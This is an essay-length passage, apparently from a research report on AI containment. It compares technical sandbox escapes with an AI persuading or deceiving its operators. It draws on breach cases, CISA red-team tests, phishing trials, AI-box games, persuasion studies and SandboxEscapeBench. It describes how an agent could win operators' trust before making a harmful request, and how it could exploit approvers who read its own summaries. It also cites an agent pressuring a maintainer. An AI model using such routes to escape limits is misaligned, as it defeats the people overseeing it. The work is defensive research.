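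At least 20 days passed between the interview and the takeover of the other two machines. If B had become suspicious in that time and told the security team, they could have replaced his computer, as they had replaced A's in June. But B would have had to admit to using a company laptop to interview for another job. Segal doesn't know whether this kept B quiet, and nothing in Binance's account indicates that B suspected anything. Still, anyone attacked through a job interview has a reason to stay silent, and Segal recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who report such an interview.

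An alert about large transfers finally exposed the attack, but only after five wallets had sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes. More than 18,000 bitcoin left afterwards. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had already used the signing service to give their own program partial control over one wallet. That permission was recorded on the Ethereum blockchain, outside Binance's systems, so it stayed valid when withdrawals stopped.

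Revoking the permission took longer because Binance had split the wallet's key among several parties to stop any one of them from misusing it, so none of them could immediately cancel the permission alone. The last unauthorised transfer went through almost four hours after the first. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, less than half of the total.

### One flaw and many victims

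The Oracle attackers needed none of this preparation. In 2025, Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and other operations, had a flaw that let anyone who could reach it over the network run code on it without logging in. Mandiant found attempts to exploit the flaw from July and successful attacks from August, possibly before Oracle knew of it. In September, people claiming to belong to Cl0p, a well-known extortion brand, emailed victims to say they had stolen documents.

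No employee had approved, reset or installed anything for the attackers. The emails put pressure on people only after the theft, so the case is a technical compromise. Neither staff training nor a second approver would have helped. Companies that kept the software off the open internet would have been much safer. The malware also had to fetch its next component from the attackers' server, so strict limits on outbound connections might have stopped it.

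That malware turned up in 3.2% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, more than any other malware. If all those intrusions began with the Oracle flaw, this one campaign accounts for at least a tenth of the cases that Mandiant attributed to exploits. Once the attackers had a working exploit, each additional victim took little extra work, whereas the help-desk callers had to start a new conversation for every company.

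Deception can spread widely too. ClickFix's fake prompts can deceive any number of visitors, and UNC6040 used the same approach against many organisations. XZ Utils is the extreme case, because deceiving one maintainer could have given attackers access to a vast number of computers. How far a deception spreads depends on the victim's authority. A help-desk worker can grant access only within the company, while a maintainer's changes reach everyone who installs the program.

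Being able to attack hundreds of companies at once matters less for a contained AI, because the boundary it faces belongs to one developer. If that developer runs thousands of sandboxes built the same way, though, one exploit could still work on many of them.

### Was there really no second check?

In some of these breaches, but not all, the attackers seem to have targeted someone who could reset, approve or install something without a second check. The help-desk calls and the app approvals fit this pattern well. Engineer B's case fits only partly, because security software checked his computer but missed the malware. Hiring fits worst, because several people normally take part in it. XZ Utils is also a poor fit, because anyone could inspect its code.

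The existing checks relied on material the attacker had supplied. The caller answered the help desk's questions, the job applicant provided the identity that everyone examined, and Jia Tan prepared the files that distributors packaged. Freund timed logins on his own machine, a measurement Jia Tan could not edit. An engineer who approves an AI agent's work after reading the agent's own summary is in the same position as the help desk.

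Even this version is hard to test on successful breaches. No check stopped the attacker in time in any of them, so anyone who looks for a missing or weak check will find one. Suppose 90% of companies let one help-desk worker reset a login unaided. If this made no difference to their risk, about 90% of breached companies would still allow it. A fair test would compare breached companies with similar ones that attackers tried and failed to enter.

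Failed attempts rarely become public. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, reported that it had turned away people who wanted to become maintainers of one project despite having had little involvement in it. Binance says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean operations in 2026, including fake job interviews, disguised developer tools and fake video-call apps. It has not published how many there were of each kind or which control stopped them. A success rate calculated from these figures (one theft in 58 attempts, or under 2%) would mean little, because the 57 include only attempts that Binance noticed and may include the June infection, which helped the attackers even though Binance caught it.

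Such spectacular cases also cannot show how common each route is. XZ Utils is the hardest to generalise from because Freund found the backdoor by chance. Similar operations may be very rare, or others may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

Early accounts can also be wrong about how attackers got in. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop but no deception. Anyone classifying the case that day would have recorded a technical compromise or an unknown origin. Four days later, the company described the fake interviews, which showed that the attackers had targeted people. Victims with less at stake may never investigate that far back, in which case the original classification remains.

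## What red teams and phishing trials measure

Authorised tests can partly show how often an attack route works when someone tries it, because the testers also know about failed attempts. The US agency CISA runs a red team that attacks government bodies and infrastructure companies, usually at their request, and publishes detailed accounts of some tests. Researchers have also run phishing trials on thousands of employees at a time.

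A red-team test shows whether skilled attackers can get into one organisation by any route the rules allow. A phishing trial usually measures only how many employees fall for a particular email.

### When the first route failed

In 2022 the red team attacked a large infrastructure company with sites across the United States. It searched more than three million internet addresses for a service it could easily exploit and found none, which, in CISA's words, "forced the team to resort to phishing". The team sent tailored emails to seven employees, built rapport with some of them and invited them to an online meeting. Two of the seven ran the malicious file that came with the invitation. One more employee fell for a second round of emails, which targeted staff with more useful accounts.

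From there the team took over the servers that control logins across the network. It reached neither of the two sensitive systems it was told to target. A multi-factor login prompt stopped it at one, and the team ran out of time before it could try its plan for the other.

In contrast, CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test in which phishing failed but a search for weak software succeeded. The team emailed 13 employees at another infrastructure organisation. One replied and ran two malicious files, but a security control the team hadn't known about stopped both. The team went back to looking for weak software and found an outdated service with a publicly known flaw. It also found a web shell, a hidden page that lets whoever finds it run commands on the server. An outside researcher had probably left it there while testing for the organisation's flaw-reporting programme. About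 two weeks after getting in through the web shell, the team controlled the Windows network.

This second case is a technical compromise, because the one successful deception led to no further access. Human error also contributed, since the organisation's security staff had warned about the outdated software and management had accepted the risk.

The two tests show how attackers react when one route is blocked better than the cloud intrusion figures do, because each test follows the same team before and after it met an obstacle. One time the team switched from software to people, and the other time from people to software. Two tests can't show how often this happens, but they show that a strong defence of either people or software doesn't necessarily end an attack.

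They are much weaker evidence about success rates. The rate was 29% (two of seven) in the first test and 8% (one of 13) in the second, or zero in the second if success means gaining access and not just deceiving an employee. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 4% to 71% and from almost zero to 36%, so the two groups of employees may have been equally easy to deceive. There is no comparable rate for software, because checking three million addresses with an automated scanner isn't three million attempts in the sense that writing to seven people is seven. Hours of work per successful entry would be a fairer comparison, but the published accounts don't include them.

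### Both channels at once

In 2023 the team spent about five months attacking a large federal agency, and got in both through a software flaw and by tricking an employee. It exploited a known web server flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months, and took over the part of the network that ran on Solaris, an older operating system, but it had no login for the Windows part. The team had also targeted several employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one opened a malicious file. The team used that employee's computer to reach a shared drive, where a former employee had left a password file. According to CISA, two of the accounts in the file had extensive administrator rights and passwords that nobody had changed in over eight years. The team used these accounts to take control of the Windows network and then get into another agency.

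The most recent pair of tests, published in August 2026, ran at the same time against a government services organisation and a water utility. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the team found a web application at the government organisation that still had its default password. The team used it to send phishing emails from a trusted internal address and got into four workstations. The configuration mistake made the deception more convincing. Of all the tests, this one is perhaps the closest to an AI agent's situation, because an agent's messages also reach staff from inside.

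In all five organisations, once the testers had access, they found passwords or keys in files they could read. At the organisation where phishing failed, one shared drive held 61 private keys and a file with a working password. The people who put them there had not been tricked into doing so. Finds like these help explain why, in Verizon's data, stolen logins turn up more often partway through an intrusion than at the start.

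### Alerts that nobody acted on

The tests also record what defenders noticed, which breach reports can only reconstruct. CISA considered the security programme of the company in the 2022 test mature, but the company never detected the intrusion. Near the end, the team took 13 actions meant to be noticed, such as creating administrator accounts and sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. Ten drew no reported response.

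More often, the software raised an alert and people didn't act on it. The unknown control that blocked the phishing files at the second infrastructure organisation also generated an alert, which nobody read. Security software at the federal agency had quarantined several of the team's tools, but checking such alerts wasn't always part of the daily routine. The agency's system administrators noticed odd behaviour and investigated it for weeks without telling the security team. After five months, CISA told the agency about the intrusion.

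At the government organisation in the 2026 tests, analysts were receiving thousands of false alarms, many rated more severe than the real ones. The red team, which was reading the analysts' email, learned that they had reviewed alerts set off by the intrusion, couldn't work out who owned the affected system or what it was for, and marked the alerts as false positives.

The water utility did much better against nearly identical methods (WaterISAC, *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*, 2026). Its staff isolated the affected computers within minutes. The testers then continued as if the break-in had worked, which is called an assumed breach (eWeek, *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). They eventually gained full control there too. The headline result that both organisations fell is therefore misleading about the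 utility, which had stopped the attack at the first stage.

Paganini attributes the different outcomes to detection and response. The government organisation's analysts had no written procedure for passing on a doubtful alert, so they tended to wait. The utility's staff investigated, brought in the engineers and wiped the machines before returning them. The comparison has only one organisation on each side, so other differences could also explain the result, but the pattern matches what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, where staff dismissed correct warnings.

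### A year of tests in percentages

CISA (2024) also summarised 143 assessments that it and the US Coast Guard carried out in fiscal year 2023. Valid accounts, meaning logins that the testers stole, guessed or found unchanged from their factory settings, accounted for 41% of the successes, and phishing came second. The companion chart, CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), lists phishing links at 26% and password cracking at 9%. Phishing emails of all kinds accounted for 37% to 39%. Exploits of internet-facing software accounted for only 5% to 6%, compared with 31% and 32% in Verizon's and Mandiant's data for 2025.

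CISA labels these figures success rates, but they add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all successes. They also match whole-number counts out of 327 (135 for valid accounts, 86 for phishing links), which suggests that the testers recorded more than two successes per assessment. Federal News Network describes the 41% as a share of the cases in which the teams gained initial access, which is right only if one assessment can include several cases. Like the breach data, the summary leaves out failed attempts, even though testers could record them.

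The low share for exploits also partly reflects how the testers work. They look for the easiest way in that won't disrupt operations, and an exploit can crash a server, whereas logging in with a stolen password would not. Some of the valid accounts may not have been the first step into a network, because Coast Guard teams often got theirs by cracking scrambled passwords, which an attacker usually has to be inside the network to collect. CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* warns that the sample is too small to give a rigorous statistical picture. The figures are good evidence that weak passwords and phishing still work against public bodies, but they do little to show that exploits fail.

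### Trials on whole workforces

Phishing trials have the large samples that red-team tests lack. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to an untrained control group or to one of several kinds of training, which appeared on screen when someone clicked a bad link. The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Having recently completed the yearly security course made no significant difference.

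The content of the email mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while nearly 31% clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. That gap is about 17 times the average effect of training.

Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for later phishing emails, but the lesson may not be the reason. Employees chose whether to finish it, and people who finish a security lesson are probably more careful to begin with. Most employees spent a minute or less on the training page.

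An earlier trial was even less favourable to training. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one large company for 15 months. Employees who were sent to a training page after falling for a simulated phishing email did not become more resistant, and some results suggested that they became more susceptible. Warnings attached to suspicious emails did help. Employees see these warnings while deciding what to do with an email, whereas they have to remember training weeks later.

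Rozema and Davis (2025) then repeated the exercise with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm, in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, and again found that training had no significant effect on clicks. They also rated in advance how hard each email was to spot as phishing, using a scale developed by NIST, the US standards agency. Click rates rose from 7% for easy emails to 15% for hard ones.

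Three large trials in three industries thus found that the usual training changes little. But the trials tested brief lessons for general staff about emails from strangers. None tested a small team that rehearses one decision, such as whether to lift a limit on an AI system.

### Employees as detectors

Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and this worked much better than the training. Roughly a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and a third or more within half an hour. Employees kept using the button throughout the 15 months, and the extra work for the company's security staff stayed manageable. A company can block an email for everyone after a few reports, so it doesn't need most employees to recognise the email as phishing.

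Speed still matters, because the attacker needs only one person to click before anyone reports the message. In Rozema and Davis's trial, the first report came before the first click in only 36% to 55% of campaigns, and training didn't significantly improve that either.

People report attacks less reliably when they haven't practised doing so. CISA's team ran simulated ransomware on nine employees' computers, and two of the nine told the security staff. Five others probably just restarted their machines. One kept closing the program and went on working. Still, the two reports were enough for the defenders to find every affected computer.

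### Five operators or a hundred employees

Click rates for a whole company say little about a handful of operators until someone adjusts them for the size of the group. Suppose each person falls for a message with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person has a 2% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 87% for 100 people but about 10% for five. A criminal who needs any foothold can write to all 100, but an AI that needs someone to widen its limits has to win over one of the few people who can do that. So "somebody always clicks", though true of a big company, overstates the risk for a small team. An attacker may still reach an operator through a colleague, as the Binance thieves did, but that takes further steps, and each can fail.

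A more effective phishing message can cancel the advantage of a small team. The table compares the 2% message with one as effective as the vacation-policy email.

| Who falls for it | 2% per person | 30.8% per person |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 5 people | 10% | 84% |
| At least one of 100 people | 87% | almost 100% |
| At least two of 5 people | 0.4% | 49% |

Sending the strong message to five people is about as likely to produce a victim as sending the weak one to 100. The last row applies where a change needs two approvals. Requiring a second approver makes the weak message nearly useless but cuts the risk from the strong one by less than half. A second approver would help even less if both approvers read the same misleading summary, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

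Repetition also helps the attacker. If five operators each get 20 messages, and each message has a 2% chance of fooling them, the probability of at least one mistake is back at 87%. At UC San Diego Health, about 10% of employees clicked on a simulated phishing link in the first month, and more than half had clicked on at least one by the eighth.

The 87% is probably too high because it assumes everyone is equally likely to fall for each message. Suppose instead that a fifth of employees fall for 10% of messages and the rest never fall for any. The average is still 2%, but a randomly chosen team of five has only a 62% chance of at least one mistake after 20 messages each, since about a third of such teams contain nobody susceptible.

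Each further message also gives someone another opportunity to report it. If a recipient falls for a message with probability p, reports it with probability r and otherwise ignores it, and the first report ends the attack, then the attacker succeeds before anyone reports with probability

p ÷ (p + r).

With p at 2% and r at 10%, this comes to one in six, however many messages the attacker sends. Raising the reporting rate to 20% would lower it to one in 11. So for a persistent attacker, the ratio of mistakes to reports matters more than the number of attempts. With a single message, though, a small team is at a disadvantage. If each recipient has a 10% chance of reporting it, at least one report is almost certain among 100 recipients, but the chance is only 41% among five.

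An AI agent's daily contact with the same engineers could make them more likely to fall for an attack and less likely to report it, because people rarely report a colleague for asking to install a software library. The red team's patient approach to seven employees in 2022 is a mild version of this. None of the three large trials included a sender the employees had known for months.

### What the rules leave out

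Red teams work under limits that real attackers don't have. CISA's team reported the web shell to the organisation right after using it, because leaving such an easy way in would have been irresponsible. That warning prompted a search in which defenders left the team with only four machines. The defenders later agreed to stop blocking the team so that the test could continue. The test therefore doesn't show how soon the defenders would have noticed the team without a warning, or how far the team would have got against full resistance.

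Time limits have a similar effect. The 2022 test lasted three months, and the team thought it had a workable plan for one of the sensitive systems when the attack phase ended. A login prompt that stops attackers for the last weeks of a test might not stop them for a year. The attackers behind the XZ Utils backdoor spent more than two years winning one maintainer's trust, which no three-month test could reproduce. The techniques in CISA's yearly chart don't include bribing staff or getting a false employee hired, so its low or missing figures for those channels reflect what the testers tried.

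On the other hand, the weaknesses testers find are real. The federal agency took more than two weeks to patch its web server after a warning. Exploit code became public during that time, and CISA found that an unknown outsider had used the same flaw.

The main difficulty with phishing trials is that a click doesn't by itself compromise an account or computer. About a third of the employees in Lain and colleagues' trial clicked on at least one link or attachment, but only about a quarter of all employees did something dangerous, such as entering a password. Even then, a real attacker might still have faced a second login check, or a control like the one that stopped both malicious files after an employee had run them. Companies also commonly let simulated emails bypass spam filters that would catch some real phishing emails.

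Phishing trials could understate the risk when the target is an operator of an AI system. An employee who types a password into a fake page gives an outsider something that may not be useful, whereas an operator who approves a change to the egress rules has already done what the AI needed, and there may be no later control to stop the AI.

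## Experiments on AI systems persuading and deceiving people

In all of these tests, people did the deceiving. People imagined machines doing it long before any machine could, and the classic example is a sealed-off AI that persuades its guard to let it out. For years, the main evidence was a game in which a person pretended to be the AI. More recently, researchers have tested real models, which have matched or beaten human persuaders at getting clicks, changing opinions and steering people towards wrong answers. Persuading an operator to lift an AI's limits may be harder, since the operator would often have to break a rule.

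### The boxed-AI argument

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered an "Oracle", an AI in a sealed environment that only answers questions. Even with a perfect seal, the AI affects the world through whoever reads its answers and acts on them, and it is useful only if somebody does. If it is skilled enough, it might persuade the reader to give it more control, for example through bribery, blackmail or a show of kindness. It might also answer questions in a way that leads to its release without the reader noticing.

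In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) treated the same worry as the computer security problem of confining a program. He proposed a protocol for a more secure environment, but claimed only that it might delay the harm while people benefited from the AI. One way to stop an AI from talking its way out is to let it answer only a few multiple-choice questions.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) argues that this would work but would make the AI far less useful and harder to study. It recommends limits that tighten as the AI becomes more capable. Past some level of intelligence, an untrusted AI should not hold two-way conversations, and at a higher level even its log files need careful handling. Today's coding assistants, by contrast, talk to engineers all day.

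Babcock and colleagues also explained why an operator differs from an ordinary weak point. They wanted containment to have several layers, so that an AI that broke through one would still face the next. But an AI that gains high-level control through its outputs can bypass the remaining layers, however many there are.

However, the boxed-AI argument assumes that the software has no flaws, which makes the operator the only way out and therefore the easiest. If the software does have flaws, the argument doesn't show which route is easier. In the main example in *The AGI Containment Problem*, an AI trained to get high scores in Super Mario Brothers finds bugs in the game, then in the system that runs the game, and ends up running its own code on a server without deceiving anyone.

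The argument also assumes that a clever enough AI could find the words to persuade even someone who had been warned and had decided to refuse. People usually cite a game as evidence for this.

### A game with a human in the AI's place

In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offered to play the part of an AI against people who thought they could keep one locked up. The two players talk by text for at least two hours, and the person guarding the AI, called the gatekeeper, wins by not letting it out. Yudkowsky would have paid a winning gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second, but he won both, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July.

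He later played three more games for higher stakes, with some people offering as much as $5,000. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him.

The most detailed later accounts come from a player who uses the name Tuxedage. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* then reports two losses as the AI. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 in all if Tuxedage had won. One game lasted two and a half hours and the other five.

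| Person playing the AI | Games | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, first two games | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, higher stakes | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tuxedage, without the win as gatekeeper | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Accounts of these games often give an escape rate of 60% to 70%, but the figure appears to have no source. Some credit the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the players met, though its page *ai boxing containment* gives no rate. The page mentions Yudkowsky's five games and another 26 by Justin Corwin, and says both men got out "on many - but not all - occasions". The figure may have started with Yudkowsky's three wins in five games, which is 60%.

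The AI won five of the ten games in the table, or 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 81%. Corwin reported on a mailing list that nearly all of his 26 gatekeepers had let the AI out, and including his games would raise the rate above 70%. But he approached his gatekeepers himself and set no time limit, so his games were not quite the same test. Even a precise rate for these players would be weak evidence of how often the AI wins in general, because people who lose as the AI have less reason to write about it or play again. In 2013 Tuxedage, who did not count Corwin's games, called a win for the AI "definitely the exception rather than the norm" across the many games people had played.

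The two gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage came away less confident. One had put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2% and the other at under 1%, but both later said they had come close to giving in. Tuxedage had been 90% and 85% confident of winning. So neither side could judge beforehand how persuadable the gatekeeper was. This is probably the most useful result of the games, because an operator's certainty that they can refuse is weak evidence that they will.

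### How the rules differ from real containment

Several of Yudkowsky's rules help the AI. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the whole two hours, can't consult a real colleague, and has sole authority to release the AI. The person playing the AI also decides the result of any test in the story, so a gatekeeper who asks to inspect the AI's code sees whatever that player describes. One of the gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage had insisted on controlling these facts himself.

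Other rules work against the AI. It can't win by tricking the gatekeeper or by getting something short of release. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player persuaded the gatekeeper's side to release nanobots of the AI's own design into the atmosphere, and still lost. Under Yudkowsky's rules, even a limited internet connection doesn't count as an escape, though it might be all a real agent needs, as when the agents at OpenAI got online through a package service.

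Money also matters. The gatekeeper who lost Yudkowsky's first high-stakes game had decided not to care about the stakes, mainly wanted to see his methods, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. But higher stakes don't necessarily make the game more realistic, because a gatekeeper may refuse to release the AI on account of the money, even after losing the argument.

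Nobody can settle these questions from the transcripts of the AI's best-known wins, because the players keep those transcripts secret. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that readers would otherwise decide the same words would not have worked on them. This is a fair point about overconfidence, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the winning arguments would help a real AI. Some readers suspect, for example, that the person playing the AI could win by pointing out that the AI's loss would make people complacent about AI. The rules seem to forbid this argument, but outsiders can't check whether it was used.

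Later games have the same problem. The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* lived with the person playing the AI, nobody had registered the game in advance, and the two kept the conversation private. Yudkowsky calls the game's results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The results show that some intelligent people who expected to refuse gave in to another human within hours, under rules that required them to keep talking.

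### AI-written emails and calls

The trials with real models have control groups and published numbers. One of the best known, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), tested phishing emails tailored to each recipient. Its system searched the web for information about a target, wrote an email and sent it without human help. The trial used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

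The researchers divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Of those sent fully automated AI emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56% when a person could correct the AI's work and 12% for generic phishing emails. The results show that tailoring the emails mattered a great deal and that AI could do it. But with about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind the 54% could be anywhere from roughly 33% to 73%, so the trial can't show that the AI was exactly as good as the experts.

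Results also vary with the audience and the email. In a 2025 trial by Heiding and a colleague, about 11% of 108 older volunteers fell for chatbot-written phishing emails. By comparison, 31% of hospital staff in San Diego clicked on a human-designed email about vacation policy.

AI systems can also hold phone conversations, where they can answer objections that a phishing email would leave unanswered. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo et al., 2024) describes a system that called 240 participants and tried to extract sensitive information from them. It succeeded with many, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls. The participants knew they were in an experiment and had no employer's real secrets to protect, which probably made them more willing to disclose the information.

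### Opinions and quiz answers

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 in short online debates. In some debates, the opponent also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. Without the facts, it did about as well as people.

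The study also reported this result as an 81% increase in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent after the debate. The two figures are nearly equivalent, since 64.4 ÷ 35.6 is about 1.81. The 81% figure does not mean that GPT-4 converted 81% of its opponents. A participant who moved one step along a five-point scale counted as more persuaded.

A much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), found that using personal information did little to make models more persuasive. It tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. The most persuasive setup moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point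 scale, compared with a control group.

The models in this study persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. This approach would be riskier for an AI agent to use on an operator than on a voter, because an engineer can check whether a build needs a package, and a false answer could end the engineer's trust in the agent. But busy engineers don't check everything, and a long technical justification may make them less likely to check.

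Most human persuaders in such studies have little reason to try hard, which makes the AI look better. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues avoided this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) by paying human persuaders for success. Participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz while a person or an AI tried over live chat to steer them to a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong.

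In the main experiment, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, participants chose the answer the AI promoted about 68% of the time, compared with 60% when paid humans did the persuading. When the promoted answer was wrong, the AI succeeded 46% of the time and the humans 35%. These figures include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Participants without a persuader got about 70% of answers right, while those with a deceptive AI got 55%. Unlike a click or a change of opinion, these mistakes cost people money. However, participants did not know they were giving anything up, whereas an operator who ignores a rule usually knows that they are.

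The AI's advantage faded with repeated contact. Schoenegger and colleagues found that people followed its advice less once they had seen that it was unreliable. This helps operators if an AI's deception becomes apparent early, as it did in the quiz.

Researchers have also tested how well models adapt to a particular person. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), models and people tried to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals. They either received a description of what the target knew and cared about or had to find out by asking. With a scripted target that responded only to relevant information, models did well when they had the description but worse than chance when they had to ask. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. When the target was a real person, models beat the human persuaders in both conditions.

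So models could be persuasive without first working out what the other person wanted. This may be enough to win over someone who has no strong view, but it's less clear that it would work on an operator. An operator may have a particular reason for refusing, such as an earlier incident or a strict manager, and the model would have to discover it. The human persuaders in the comparison were also fairly weak, and a practised confidence trickster would be harder to beat. When one target worried that a proposal would make AI less safe, the human persuader replied that safety errors "can be fixed later".

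### From changing a mind to breaking a rule

The participants in these trials were mostly free to do what the AI wanted, such as change their mind about a tax policy or pick a different quiz answer. An operator who opens a network connection without authorisation, by contrast, leaves a record and may lose their job. An agent could therefore convince an engineer that a restriction was pointless and still fail to get the engineer to remove it.

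Prisons suggest that this gap can be large. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that Yudkowsky probably couldn't talk a prison guard into releasing him within a few hours, even though he won about half of his games as the AI. Guards rarely release prisoners voluntarily, even prisoners who are cleverer than the guards, so cleverness alone is usually not enough.

But a guard has no right to release anyone, and a missing prisoner is easy to notice. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper has both the authority and the physical means to open the box. The prison comparison is therefore partly evidence that clear rules and quick detection work, and it offers little reassurance to a company without them. Many AI operators are more like the help-desk workers who reset logins for criminals, because those workers were allowed to reset logins. If an engineer may approve new network connections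 alone, an agent may need only a plausible technical reason to get one approved, since the engineer would break no rule by agreeing.

Long contact can help the AI as well as the operator. The quiz participants learned to distrust an AI that deceived them repeatedly, but an agent could be honest for months before making one harmful request. Suppose an engineer starts with no idea how often the agent's requests are harmful and learns only from experience. After n harmless requests in a row, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one is harmful at

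1 ÷ (n + 2).

After ten harmless requests this is about 8%, and after 500 it is 0.2%. At that rate, if a proper check takes ten minutes, the engineer would expect to spend more than 80 hours on checks to find one harmful request, and might reasonably skip most of them. The formula assumes that the next request resembles the earlier ones. An agent that behaves well until it needs something would violate that assumption, as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils after two years of useful fixes.

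In a well-known case from 2022, Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to find out whether LaMDA, a model trained for conversation, used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts that he began to suspect the model was sentient, became convinced of it over long conversations, and went public. Google later dismissed him, saying that he had broken its confidentiality rules.

Nobody had instructed LaMDA to win Lemoine over, so this wasn't social engineering in the usual sense. He also didn't give the model any new access. But he did break what his employer considered a rule, after talking to a system far weaker than current ones. Lemoine was one of many people who talked to LaMDA, so his case shows only that this can happen and can't be used to estimate how often.

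An operator who has been persuaded by an AI can help it only within the operator's own authority. The same is true of people outside the company. For example, the software maintainer whom an agent pressured in 2026 was an outsider who could not have changed the agent's limits.

### An experiment with trained operators

To close the gap, researchers would have to test people who do this job over several weeks, with a rule they know and have a reason to keep. They could recruit engineers who already approve code or answer alerts, and have each work with a coding agent. The engineers would agree in advance to an unannounced test, as in a workplace phishing exercise. The rule might be that nobody adds a network connection without approval from the security team. The control for adding a connection would be a dummy, so breaking the rule would not open a real one.

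The agent would ask some engineers for a connection on the first day and others after three weeks of honest, useful work. Comparing these groups would show whether familiarity makes people more willing to break the rule or better at noticing that something is odd. A third group would work with an agent that gets stuck on the same task but never asks for anything. Some engineers will break the rule on their own to get the work done, and without this group researchers would mistake their impatience for persuasion.

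Human red-teamers could take the agent's place in another group. Babcock and colleagues suggested something similar in 2016, with a security researcher acting under the constraints an AI would face. Researchers could also test a defence by giving half of the engineers a third party to oversee their conversations. *LLM Wardens* (2026) is about using such overseers to reduce adversarial persuasion.

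The study should record whether operators report the agent's requests as well as whether they approve them, since an operator who refuses but tells nobody leaves the agent free to try a colleague.

The study would also need to be large. If 2% of engineers broke the rule without persuasion and 10% did so with it, researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many operators, so several developers would probably have to run the study together. A small pilot could easily be misleading. Even if one operator in ten would give in, everyone in a group of 30 would refuse about 4% of the time.

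Researchers would have to instruct the agent to seek the connection, so the result would measure its ability, not its inclination. The most useful addition for developers deciding where to spend money would be a second test in which the same model looks for a technical way out of the same company's sandbox. If both tests recorded hours of work and alerts per success, developers could compare the two routes directly.

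## Experiments on whether AI agents leave weak sandboxes

A model that looks for a technical way out of a sandbox doesn't have to persuade anyone, but it does need a sandbox with a hole in it. Whether it then escapes depends on its ability, meaning whether it can get through the hole if it tries, and on its inclination, meaning whether it tries at all. For a single run, the chance of an escape is roughly

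chance of a usable hole × chance that the agent tries it × chance that the attempt works.

To test ability, researchers tell a model to escape, which effectively sets the probability that it tries to one. To test inclination, they give it ordinary work in a sandbox that is easy to leave and never suggest leaving. Neither test measures how often real sandboxes have holes, which depends on the people who configure and patch them.

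### Models told to escape

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026, to test whether AI models can escape container sandboxes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks, each with a known weakness deliberately added to the sandbox. The strongest models in the first round usually succeeded against common misconfigurations and less often against harder targets. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time at the third of five difficulty levels and never at the two hardest levels.

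These results were soon out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once, although it had up to 40 times the computing budget per attempt.

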